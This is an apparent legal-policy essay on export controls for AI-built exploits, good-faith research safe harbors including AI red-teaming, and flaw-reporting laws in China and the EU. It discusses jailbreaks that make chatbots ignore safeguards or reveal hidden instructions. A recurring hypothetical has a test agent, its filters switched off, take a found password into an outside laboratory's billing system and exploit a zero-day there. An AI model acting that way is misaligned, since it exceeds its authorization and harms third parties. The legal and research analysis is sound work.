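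Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not apply to U.S. permanent residents. Licence exception ACE allows most deemed exports, so a Chinese engineer at a laboratory in California can read exploit-building notes unless the engineer is acting for the Chinese government. The company would need a licence before showing the notes to an Iranian colleague without U.S. permanent residency.

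### The EU and UK lists

EU Regulation 2021/821 and the UK's dual-use list use the same control numbers for intrusion tools because both follow the Wassenaar Arrangement. Both regimes also exempt technology shared for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Neither has a general deemed-export rule, so showing exploit-building notes to a foreign colleague in Paris or London is not normally an export.

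Both treat making listed software or technology available electronically to someone abroad as an export. This clearly covers a file that a foreign customer can download from a server, but it is less clear that it covers a model that stays on the server and that the customer can only query remotely.

The EU regulation also has a rule for unlisted "cyber-surveillance" items, meaning those specially designed to covertly monitor people through their data. An exporter needs authorization if the authorities warn that such an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such a use through its own checks must tell the authorities. The rule is aimed at spyware and would rarely apply to an ordinary exploit test on a server.

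### When an agent writes the exploit

The exploit is the easiest part to classify. The bureau says the intrusion-software entries do not cover unpublished exploits, and its reasoning does not depend on whether a person or an AI wrote them. It also says it would not ask a company for the technical details of a zero-day to grant a licence, which should reassure a developer worried about the equities process. Sanctions and lists of restricted recipients still apply, and military exploits may fall under the stricter rules for arms exports.

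It is also fairly clear that a tester who runs software on a server in the United States against a client's systems abroad does not export the software. Installing it on the client's network first could be an export. An agent may do either during one job, so the contractor should decide in advance whether the agent may copy its tools onto the target.

It is much harder to say whether the agent is software "specially designed or modified" to generate intrusion software. It does generate exploits in the ordinary sense. But the US definition of "specially designed" covers software with properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled function, and it excludes some software developed for general purposes. There is a good argument that a model that also drafts invoices and translates letters is general-purpose. The bureau's 2022 answers address only conventional tools.

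The claim gets weaker as the developer adapts the model for hacking. A version trained further on exploit-writing looks "modified" for that purpose. A model whose filters are switched off for an assessment is harder to classify, because the change exposes an ability the model already had. The toolkit around the model may be easier to classify. The bureau says the controls cover tools specially designed to launch exploits, but not scanners that only find flaws. A toolkit that lets an agent break in and extract data could therefore be a listed item even if the model inside it is not.

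An agent's log may need more careful handling than the exploit it built, because a log that explains how the agent built the exploit may contain technology for developing intrusion software under 4E001.c. A log that records only which products the agent examined probably doesn't. The entry has no exemption for explanations written by a model, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that a model's outputs could count as controlled technology.

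Rozenshtein thinks export controls fit a model's weights, the numbers that let someone run a copy of it, better than they fit its outputs. The Biden administration created an export-control entry for some weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Without such an entry, a regulator could try to treat the weights as technology for developing exploits. That argument seems weak for a general-purpose model, since most of what its weights encode is unrelated to exploits.

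### The licence order of June 2026

In a letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department went well beyond the intrusion-software rules by requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

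The dispute was about hacking ability. A tester had found a way past Fable 5's filters, and Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

Commerce did not rely on the intrusion-software entries when it extended export controls to advanced AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two other grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. If the models were already listed under 4D004, exports to most destinations would have needed a licence unless ACE applied. The department's use of other grounds is some evidence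 that it did not think the models were listed, though relying on 4D004 would not have achieved what it wanted, because ACE would have let most foreign customers keep their access.

The order's weakest point was its treatment of access as an export. The bureau had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees the model's answers but never its weights or source code. According to the essay, the government would probably reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training another model on enough of its answers. But the comparison with finished programs favours Anthropic, because people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the regulations still exclude finished programs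 from the deemed-export rule.

Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators doubted the existing law covered it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, and the bureau's head later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

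On 26 June, Commerce let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the 30 June letter as also covering deemed exports. The withdrawal restored access but did not settle whether giving access to a model counts as an export. While the original order applied in full, Anthropic would have needed a licence before even an allied government's tester, such as AISI, could use the models.

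A later rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, concerns advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, the rule does not address whether logging in to a model is an export.

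### Sending one exploit to three places

Suppose a US developer's model produces a working exploit for a program that a German company sells. The program includes a component that a volunteer in China maintains. The developer wants to send the exploit to AISI, the German vendor and the Chinese maintainer. It also has the agent's log, which explains how to build the exploit, and a toolkit for launching it. Nothing has been published, the toolkit uses no encryption and falls under 4D004, and none of the recipients is on a sanctions or restricted-party list. The American rules give these results:

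| Recipient | Exploit | Log | Toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No licence | No licence, under ACE | No licence, under ACE |
| German vendor | No licence | No licence, as vulnerability disclosure | No licence, under ACE |
| Private maintainer in China | No licence | No licence, as vulnerability disclosure | No licence under ACE if the maintainer needs it for the repair |
| Maintainer acting for the Chinese government | No licence | No licence, as vulnerability disclosure | Licence needed |

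AISI wants the log to judge what the model can do and isn't responsible for repairing the program, so the developer should not rely on the disclosure exemption. ACE applies even though AISI is a government body, because the UK is outside Group D. If the developer had reason to know that AISI would pass the log to GCHQ to help break into a suspect's phone, ACE would no longer apply, because the phone's owner has not authorized the break-in. The American rules also cover re-exports, so AISI would have to check them before forwarding the log to another country.

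The 2017 amendments were meant to protect transfers like the German one, since the vendor will use the log to help repair the program. The developer could also send the toolkit under ACE, but the vendor can probably reproduce the flaw with the exploit alone.

The bureau says that the disclosure exemption for technology applies to any type of recipient, so it covers a maintainer in China, even one who works for the state. When sending the exploit and log, the developer should still remove parts of the log that teach general methods and do not help with the repair, because the exemption covers only what the developer shares to resolve this flaw.

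The exemption covers technology but not software, so it does not apply to the toolkit. ACE lets a private maintainer in China receive the toolkit for vulnerability disclosure, but not someone at a state-run research institution. An online username may not reveal whether the maintainer works for such an institution. The simplest solution is not to export the toolkit. China also restricts sending undisclosed flaws abroad, which could affect what the maintainer can send back.

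## Legal protection for good-faith researchers

Export law's disclosure exemptions help researchers report a flaw to the people who will repair it, but they don't excuse unlawful access used to find it. Someone who probes a live system without permission may have broken a hacking law before reporting anything. The CFAA and the Computer Misuse Act have no general exception for good intentions, so researchers rely on other safe harbors: a prosecutor's policy, a copyright exemption, a promise by the system's owner or, in a few countries, a statute.

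### The 2022 charging policy

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy is in *9-48.000*, a chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid any harm. The researcher must also use the results mainly to improve the safety of the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or of their users. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

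The definition is useful because it does not mention the owner's permission, and a researcher who has permission generally doesn't need a prosecutor to decline to bring charges.

The policy also reduces some of the uncertainty that *Van Buren* left. Prosecutors will not charge someone with "exceeding authorized access" merely because a contract automatically withdrew permission when some condition was met. That probably protects a tester whose password still works on Monday after the client's permission expired on Sunday night. But if the owner sends a clear written demand to stop, and the researcher receives and understands it, the department treats any later access as unauthorized.

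A researcher cannot enforce any of this in court, because the manual says the policy creates no rights. The safeguards are internal to the Department of Justice. According to the department's announcement, prosecutors must consult its computer crime section before bringing a CFAA charge, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to go ahead against the section's advice.

The law firm WSGR warns that the Justice Department's policy gives no concrete legal protection and points to the word "solely". A contractor that tests for a fee, or a researcher hoping for a bounty, might have to argue that money was not a second purpose. WSGR also cites a case from 2000 in which the department charged someone who had found a flaw in an email system and reported it to the provider. The department dropped the charges only after the defendant appealed. SC Magazine reported that in 2022 a Justice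 Department official told researchers to "take the W" while the government worked on defining good faith.

The DOJ's charging policy has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. It also does not bind state prosecutors.

### What an owner can promise

The owner of a system can authorize a researcher to test it, which the Justice Department can't do. If a company publishes a policy that authorizes testing of its website, someone who follows the policy has not accessed the site without authorization, whoever brings the case. A bare promise not to sue is weaker because it binds only the company.

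CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01, issued in September 2020, required civilian federal agencies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy within 180 days. Each policy had to list the systems in scope and the kinds of testing allowed. Each agency also had to treat good-faith efforts to follow its policy as authorized and commit not to recommend or pursue legal action over them. An agency could start with a single internet-facing system but had to include all such systems within two years.

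Private companies can copy model terms, such as those published by the volunteer project disclose.io. Under these terms, the system owner authorizes the research under hacking laws, gives up claims for bypassing technical controls, and waives any conflicting terms of service. The project's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* explains that owners need this help because the core activities of researchers and criminals can look the same.

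HackerOne, which runs disclosure and bounty programmes for other organisations, has offered its "Gold Standard" terms since 2022, using the Justice Department's definition of good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* argues that protection should apply by default, even if the researcher accepted no terms beforehand, and that a company should not be able to withdraw it later. It also argues that the company alone should not decide whether someone acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they are supposed to refer to best practice, but HackerOne does not name anyone to resolve the dispute. Adopting the terms does not add systems to a programme's scope.

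Individual companies often promise less than the model, and occasionally more:

- IBM (2025) uses the same definition but requires the researcher to avoid harm to IBM as well as to the public, and adds further conditions.
- GitHub promises not to sue over "accidental or good faith violations" of its policy. Before it gives details of a report to another affected company, it obtains that company's commitment not to take legal action against the researcher.
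- Anthropic, in the bounty policy it posted in May 2026, will not take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort "in our sole determination". They must prove a flaw with as little intrusion as possible, keep no data and stay out of other people's accounts.

Anthropic's terms also require researchers to comply with all applicable laws, but do not explicitly authorize the research. This omission matters because whether the access is lawful depends on whether Anthropic authorized it. An invitation to test surely implies some permission, and a court would probably agree, but the HackerOne wording leaves less room for dispute.

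### The copyright exemption

Copyright law matters to security testing because software is copyrighted. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, generally prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Extracting locked software from a phone to look for flaws could therefore be unlawful even if the researcher owns the phone.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions. The current one for security research, printed in the Federal Register (2024), applies to good-faith work on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer or network whose owner or operator has authorized it. The Justice Department took its definition of good-faith research from the Copyright Office but dropped this condition. The copyright version also requires the work to be done in an "environment" designed to avoid harm, which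 suits a laboratory better than a live network.

An evaluator that buys a current phone and has a model test it on a bench fits the exemption well, but one that probes a stranger's server does not. The exemption is explicitly not a defence under the CFAA or any other law.

Researchers must get the exemption renewed every three years. In October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that the Register of Copyrights intends to recommend that the Librarian of Congress renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030, according to the office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*.

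### Defences in European law

Belgium has protected researchers by statute since February 2023, and now does so through its 2024 law implementing NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. A person who looks for flaws without the owner's consent commits no hacking offence if they meet the law's conditions. They must have no fraudulent or harmful intent, and do no more than is necessary and proportionate to verify and report the flaw. They must send a first notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of discovery and a full report within 72 hours, and may not publish without the centre's agreement. For some sensitive bodies, including the intelligence services, the researcher needs written agreement in advance.

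Portugal followed with a decree in December 2025. The researcher's only aim must be to find flaws and improve security by disclosing them, with no financial gain beyond ordinary professional pay. The decree rules out methods such as phishing, stealing passwords, installing malware and flooding a service. The researcher must report flaws immediately and, within ten days of their repair, delete any data obtained.

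Both laws protect researchers more firmly than the American policy does, because a defendant can rely on them in court. In exchange, researchers must report the vulnerabilities they find to the state. A Belgian researcher also loses control over when to publish, so Project Zero's threat to publish after 90 days would not work there without the national centre's support.

In November 2024, Germany's justice ministry published a draft of a similar rule. Access would not be "unauthorized" if the researcher intended to find and report a flaw and the access was necessary for that. The draft lapsed after the governing coalition collapsed the same month. The parties that formed the next government promised legal certainty for security research in their 2025 coalition agreement.

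In Britain, ministers planned to add a defence to the Computer Misuse Act through a National Security Bill. *Policy Pulse* reported in June 2026 that it would protect only British nationals who hold active accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, about 300 of the roughly 69,600 people in the profession. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform, wants courts to consider instead whether the conduct's benefits outweighed its harms, whether it was proportionate, what the person intended and whether they were competent. In *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors*, the campaign had welcomed the American instruction to decline prosecution.

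Accreditation has one advantage: researchers know before they start whether they qualify for the defence, whereas under CyberUp's test they would find out afterwards, perhaps from a jury. But requiring accreditation would exclude more than 99% of the profession and every foreign researcher, which would leave most of the present problem unsolved.

The table compares what the different protections leave open.

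| Protection | Whom it binds | Civil suits | State and foreign law | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Federal prosecutors, as an internal rule | Open | Open | Covers research on anyone's system, but the owner can still sue |
| Federal agency disclosure policy | The agency | The agency gives up its own | Other prosecutors decide for themselves, but authorization helps the defence | A supplier's systems need the supplier's consent |
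| Copyright exemption | Anyone bringing a section 1201 claim for circumvention | Hacking and contract claims stay open | Open | Needs a lawfully acquired device or the owner's authorization |
| Belgian and Portuguese statutes | Prosecutors and criminal courts in that country | Open at least for conduct outside the conditions | Other countries' laws stay open | No consent needed from most owners |
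| Company safe harbor | The company | The company gives up its own | As for an agency | Others can sue; some companies offer support |

### When the AI system is what the researcher tests

Researchers may test an AI system, for instance by trying to get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards, or use one to test other software, as when an agent attacks a hospital's appointment system. The campaign for AI safe harbors has mostly concerned tests of AI systems themselves.

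The best-known proposal for protecting good-faith researchers dates from March 2024, when Shayne Longpre and more than twenty other researchers asked AI developers to commit not to sue people who evaluate their models in good faith or close those people's accounts. Suspending a researcher can stop a study in an afternoon and costs a developer much less than a lawsuit. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre adds that researchers worry about their chances of getting jobs at the companies, and that companies give explicit permission only through programmes whose members they select.

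*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) brought the idea to American policymakers. Progress was slow, and *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged outside evaluation.

A follow-up paper that year, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, addressed what should happen after someone finds a problem. Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a centre to pass reports between developers. The centre borrows from CERT/CC's practice. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat another's, much as a flaw in a shared software library can affect many products.

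These researchers need protection from hacking law only if a prompt can count as unauthorized access. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that testing the security of any operational system could violate the CFAA, and that this probably applied to research on attacking AI models. Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar returned to the question in 2024, after *Van Buren*, and argued that the law on prompt attacks was still unclear.

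When a customer with a valid account persuades a chatbot to write something its developer trained it to refuse, it is hard to say which part of the computer was off limits, because the customer was allowed to send prompts and read the replies. The refusal looks more like a rule about use, and under *Van Buren* breaking such a rule is not enough to make access unauthorized. If the prompt instead makes the chatbot hand over another customer's files, the case looks much more like ordinary hacking, since the customer was never entitled to those files. Prompts that reveal hidden instructions or internal settings fall between these cases when the developer tried to keep that information private with a filter that didn't work. Under the Justice Department's policy, a technical barrier can show that a person knew access was forbidden even if the barrier failed, so the policy offers little reassurance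 to researchers whose work is to defeat such barriers.

The good-faith policy is also a poor fit for some AI research because it covers tests for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a study of whether a model discriminates against tenants is not clearly such a test. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that researchers who probe a model's safeguards may feed it false information, which creates a risk under anti-fraud laws as well as hacking law.

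#### The exemption refused in 2024

Supporters of AI research asked the Copyright Office for an exemption covering work on bias and other harmful output. The Justice Department's computer crime section stressed the value of such research in a letter. In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights recommended denying the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress agreed.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) found that researchers working on services run by others were hindered by the fear of suspension under the terms of service, not by copyright law. An exemption from that law would not restore a suspended account. The researchers described getting around bans by opening new accounts or borrowing a colleague's, but most federal district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission. The proposed wording was also self-defeating,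 because it covered research that the platform had authorized, and authorized researchers would not need the exemption.

NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed. It accepted that section 1201 would not apply to most of the research, but it thought some prompts might count as circumvention, and it believed academics who said the law was deterring them. It wanted an exemption that required neither a lawfully acquired device nor the operator's permission.

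The Copyright Office refused the exemption, but its reasons gave the researchers much of what they had wanted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* interprets them as confirming that using jailbreak prompts, opening new accounts after a ban and bypassing rate limits do not, on their own, violate section 1201. A researcher threatened with a copyright suit could cite those reasons, though they are less secure protection than an exemption. Breaking encryption to study a model for reasons other than security may still be unlawful.

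#### HackerOne's AI terms and the developers

HackerOne published a separate AI research safe harbor in January 2026. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorized, takes no legal action, waives some of its terms of service and supports the researcher if a third party sues. The terms cover only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

That limit matters because one company often builds its product on another's model. An airline can authorize tests of its booking chatbot, but the developer of the underlying model may still object to the prompts. HackerOne described the reverse case to the Copyright Office, in which a developer welcomes testing but the businesses running its model do not. In either case the researcher needs a promise from both companies, much as a tester on a rented server must satisfy both the customer and the host.

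The leading developers have kept more control than HackerOne's terms would leave them. CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process and commissions their work itself. Anthropic's bounty policy places jailbreaks and harmful output out of scope and gives an email address for reporting them. The policy doesn't forbid research on them, but a safe harbor for finding "vulnerabilities" in accordance with the policy may not cover work that is out of scope.

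### Good faith when an agent leaves its scope

Little of this was written for an evaluator that uses an AI system to attack other systems. Suppose the contractor in the hospital example meant no harm, but learned an hour later that its agent had found a password and used it to enter the outside laboratory's billing system.

The Justice Department's definition doesn't require the laboratory's consent, but the contractor would struggle to meet two of its conditions. The researcher must access the computer solely to test or correct a security flaw, and the contractor was measuring a model, not trying to improve the laboratory's security. The results must also be used mainly for the safety of the kind of system entered or its users, but these results would go into a report on what the model can do. The contractor could reply that such reports help defenders everywhere, including laboratories.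 That is true, but relying on it would stretch the definition's wording a long way.

The harm-avoidance requirement depends on whether the work was designed to avoid harm, so one accident does not settle whether an evaluator meets it. An evaluator has a stronger argument if it blocked outside addresses, had someone watching and ended the run as soon as the laboratory's name appeared. The argument is weaker if it gave the agent an open connection, switched off the model's filters and read the logs the following week, because it then has little evidence beyond its stated intentions.

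The other protections mostly fail at the laboratory's door:

- The hospital's promise covers the hospital's systems. If the laboratory has a safe harbor of its own, the entry must fall within its terms, and terms like Anthropic's forbid attacks that compromise someone else's account.
- The copyright exemption does not apply because the laboratory authorized nothing. The contractor may not need it, since the agent used a valid password and most district courts would not call that circumvention.
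- Belgian law asks whether each step was necessary to verify and report a flaw. An agent collecting whatever brings it closer to its goal would struggle to meet that, and the contractor would have 24 hours to send the first notice.
- Portugal's ban on stealing passwords could defeat the defence immediately, although a lawyer might argue about whether an agent that comes across a password has stolen it.

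The contractor's best protection from federal charges is therefore that nobody at the company knew the agent was in the laboratory. Prosecutors must be prepared to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official who helped develop the good-faith policy, reached a similar view of the real intrusions of 2026. He told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". This protection doesn't depend on good faith, so it would cover a careless evaluator as well as a careful one, at least until someone at the company read the log and let the agent continue.

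## Laws that require flaws to be reported to the state

Belgium and Portugal protect researchers on condition that they report what they find to the authorities. China and the European Union have gone further and made reporting compulsory for companies that make software and devices. China's rules cover every flaw a maker learns about in its products. The EU's cover only flaws that attackers are already using, plus some serious incidents. (Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse, relies on voluntary submissions.)

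### China's 2021 rules

China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry jointly issued rules on security flaws in network products on 12 July 2021, and the rules took effect that September. Mok (2021) explains in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* that a "network product provider" must make sure flaws in its products are patched promptly and help users protect themselves. The provider must also report each flaw to the industry ministry within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*.

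The two-day limit applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw. A Chinese software company whose AI agent finds a flaw on Monday has until Wednesday to tell the ministry, probably well before it has a patch.

English-language accounts disagree about whether China requires outside researchers to report flaws to the government. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) states that anyone in China who finds a flaw must do so, and USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, also says the duty covers researchers. The wording of the rules suggests otherwise. The duty to report within two days applies to vendors, while Article 6, as translated in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, only "encourages" other organisations and individuals to report flaws.

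Outsiders may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, according to B2B Cyber Security. They may tell the product's maker, even a foreign one, but no other organisation or individual overseas. A researcher in Shanghai could therefore report a flaw in Windows to Microsoft, but could not ask CERT/CC in Pittsburgh to pass it on. A Chinese AI developer could not include an unpublished flaw in a report to AISI either.

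### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, maintains Log4j, a free logging library that many Java programs include. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a very serious flaw in Log4j to Apache, which released a fix in December. Later that month, the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald reported that China's industry ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner in its threat-information platform for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

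The rules allowed Alibaba Cloud to tell Apache about the flaw. It is less clear whether they required the company to tell the ministry, because Apache made Log4j. The ministry could have argued that Alibaba Cloud's own products contained the library, which would make the company a provider with a flaw to report. It didn't have to prove this, because it only ended a partnership. But a Chinese AI developer that finds a flaw in someone else's software would be unwise to assume that it can safely skip reporting to the ministry because the rules use the word "encourages".

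### Do the reports reach state hackers?

In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) describes zero-days as a strategic resource in the competition between the United States and China. The main worry about China's reporting rules is therefore who else can read the flaw reports.

Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, traced flaw reports from the industry ministry to China's national emergency response centre. The centre's partners included an office of the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service that also runs hacking operations. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* presents this as clear evidence that state-sponsored hackers receive the flaws. The USCC had stated in 2022 that the intelligence service exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future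 (2023), a security company, wrote more cautiously that China's policies on flaws had "likely" helped its state hacking groups share exploits.

The evidence that intelligence officers can get the reports is stronger than the evidence that they use them in attacks. Proving such use would require matching an exploit to an earlier report to the ministry, which is nearly impossible without seeing the database. A foreign vendor still has good reason to worry, because the ministry receives reports within two days and Ablon and Bogart found that skilled developers can sometimes build an exploit within a week.

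### Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which means most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty in Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026. This duty covers products already on the market. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product.

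A manufacturer must report any "actively exploited vulnerability", meaning a flaw that reliable evidence shows a "malicious actor" has used against a system without its owner's permission. It must also report any severe incident affecting its product's security, such as an intruder inserting malicious code into the product's updates.

| Report | Actively exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
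| Early warning, within 24 hours of becoming aware | That it exists, and the EU countries where the product is available, if known | The same, and whether the manufacturer suspects unlawful or malicious acts |
| Notification, within 72 hours of becoming aware | The general nature of the flaw and exploit, and what users can do | The nature of the incident and a first assessment |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available: severity, any known attacker, details of the fix | Within a month of the notification: severity, likely cause, measures taken |

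The 14 days start when a fix is available, so Article 14 does not set a deadline for producing one. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw or incident and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer does not tell them promptly, the authorities can.

Manufacturers file through the Single Reporting Platform, an online system run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and to one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country where the manufacturer makes its security decisions. That team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available. An American company with no EU base files in the country of its main EU representative or, failing that, of its main importer, distributor or group of users.

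Fines for breaching Article 14 can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can be fined for missing the later deadlines.

#### The first months

Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported on 14 September that the platform was live. According to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the private guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the platform opened without recording when the manufacturer became aware of the problem, although all the early deadlines depend on it. The Commission's guidance treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. A company that receives a customer's complaint on Friday and confirms an attack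 on Monday should therefore keep its own record of what it knew each day.

It is too early to tell whether the reports have helped anyone. ENISA's first report on trends is not due until September 2028, and the Commission has until then to assess the platform.

The duties and dates have not changed since reporting began. The July guidance is non-binding and changed neither. In April, the Commission added Delegated Regulation 2026/881 (reproduced in Springlex, 2026), which sets out when a national team may delay passing on a report.

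#### Telling a component's maintainer

Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and share any fix it has written. This duty covers open-source components and applies whether or not the flaw has been exploited. A company that sells a booking system built on the two volunteers' program would have to tell them about the flaw, even if it had already patched its own copy.

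The duty to report component flaws is separate from Article 14 and has no deadline in hours. It starts later, on 11 December 2027, and applies to products sold before that date only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards.

### When the laws reach an AI-found flaw

Neither law distinguishes between flaws found by a person and flaws found by an AI. The duties of a company that knows about a flaw depend mainly on whether it makes the affected product. The table covers a case in which an AI developer finds a new flaw during a test it was entitled to run, and nobody has used the flaw in an attack.

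| What the developer was testing | Developer in China | Developer selling in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Its own product | Tells the ministry within two days | No report to the state |
| Another company's product | May tell the maker; the rules encourage reporting, and Alibaba Cloud's experience suggests telling the ministry too | No duty; may report voluntarily |
| A component that its own product includes | Two days, because its own product has the flaw | No report to the state; must tell the maintainer from December 2027 |

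If the developer later learns that criminals are using a flaw in its own product, and that product is sold in the EU, the EU's 24-hour reporting deadline applies even if the attack took place in Ohio. This is because the definition of an actively exploited flaw has no territorial limit.

An AI developer's "own product" is not always easy to identify. A coding agent that customers install on their computers is a product with digital elements. The European Union counts the remote service behind the agent as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for that service and the agent could not perform one of its functions without it. A chatbot that people use only through a website looks more like a cloud service, which other EU law covers.

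Open-source maintainers often fall outside Article 14. The two volunteers make no money from their program, so they are not manufacturers and have no duty to report as such. An organisation such as a foundation can be an "open-source software steward" if it provides sustained support for open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards must report actively exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, but they cannot be fined for failing to do so.

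A company in both markets could face conflicting duties. Suppose a Chinese router maker learns that criminals are exploiting an unpublished flaw in routers it sells in Germany. It must describe the general nature of the flaw to a European CSIRT within 72 hours. The Chinese limit on sharing flaws abroad would seem to forbid this, because the CSIRT is an overseas organisation and did not make the router, at least if the description counts as vulnerability information. The company could ask the Chinese ministry for permission, but it would have little time to get an answer.

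### An agent uses a zero-day on a stranger's system

As it stands, the hospital example does not trigger Article 14. The agent exploited the flaw in the volunteers' program only on a system whose owner had agreed to the test, and it entered the laboratory's systems with a password. But suppose the laboratory's billing system is a product sold by a Dutch company and includes the volunteers' program, and the agent got in through the same flaw.

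The agent exploited a vulnerability without the owner's permission, and the contractor's logs are reliable evidence of this. The flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if a malicious actor exploited it, and the Act does not define "malicious actor."

The contractor would argue that there was no malice. The definition already requires that the owner gave no permission, so the word "malicious" would be redundant if it only meant entering without permission. It presumably refers to bad intent. The contractor wanted to measure a model and did not know the agent was in the laboratory. The agent is not a legal person, and it would be odd to make a Dutch company's duties depend on whether a language model can be malicious.

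A regulator could reply that the Act exists to protect users. Its preamble treats any exploited flaw in a widely sold product as a threat to the whole EU market, and the billing system's other customers are just as exposed whatever the contractor intended. Robert Morris did not mean his 1988 worm to crash computers, but people running the programs it exploited urgently needed to know about the flaws. The regulator could add that an agent that breaks in and takes data to reach its goal behaves like a malicious actor.

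The preamble also excludes flaws that people discover "with no malicious intent" through good-faith testing, but this offers the contractor limited help. The testing must be meant to promote the security or safety of "the system owner and its users", and the contractor wasn't trying to make the laboratory safer. The exclusion also concerns how someone discovered the flaw, but here the agent went on to use it against a stranger.

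The contractor's reading is probably better, since a court should hesitate to ignore a word in a definition that can lead to large fines. But the result is poor, because an exploit has worked against a real company and need not be reported to the state.

#### What the Dutch company knows

The Dutch company has to decide whether to report before it knows what the contractor intended. If the laboratory calls on Sunday to say that someone has broken in through the billing system and copied files, this will look to the company like an ordinary attack. Once it is reasonably certain of that, it should send the early warning within 24 hours. If the contractor explains on Wednesday that the intruder was a test agent, the company can add this to its later reports.

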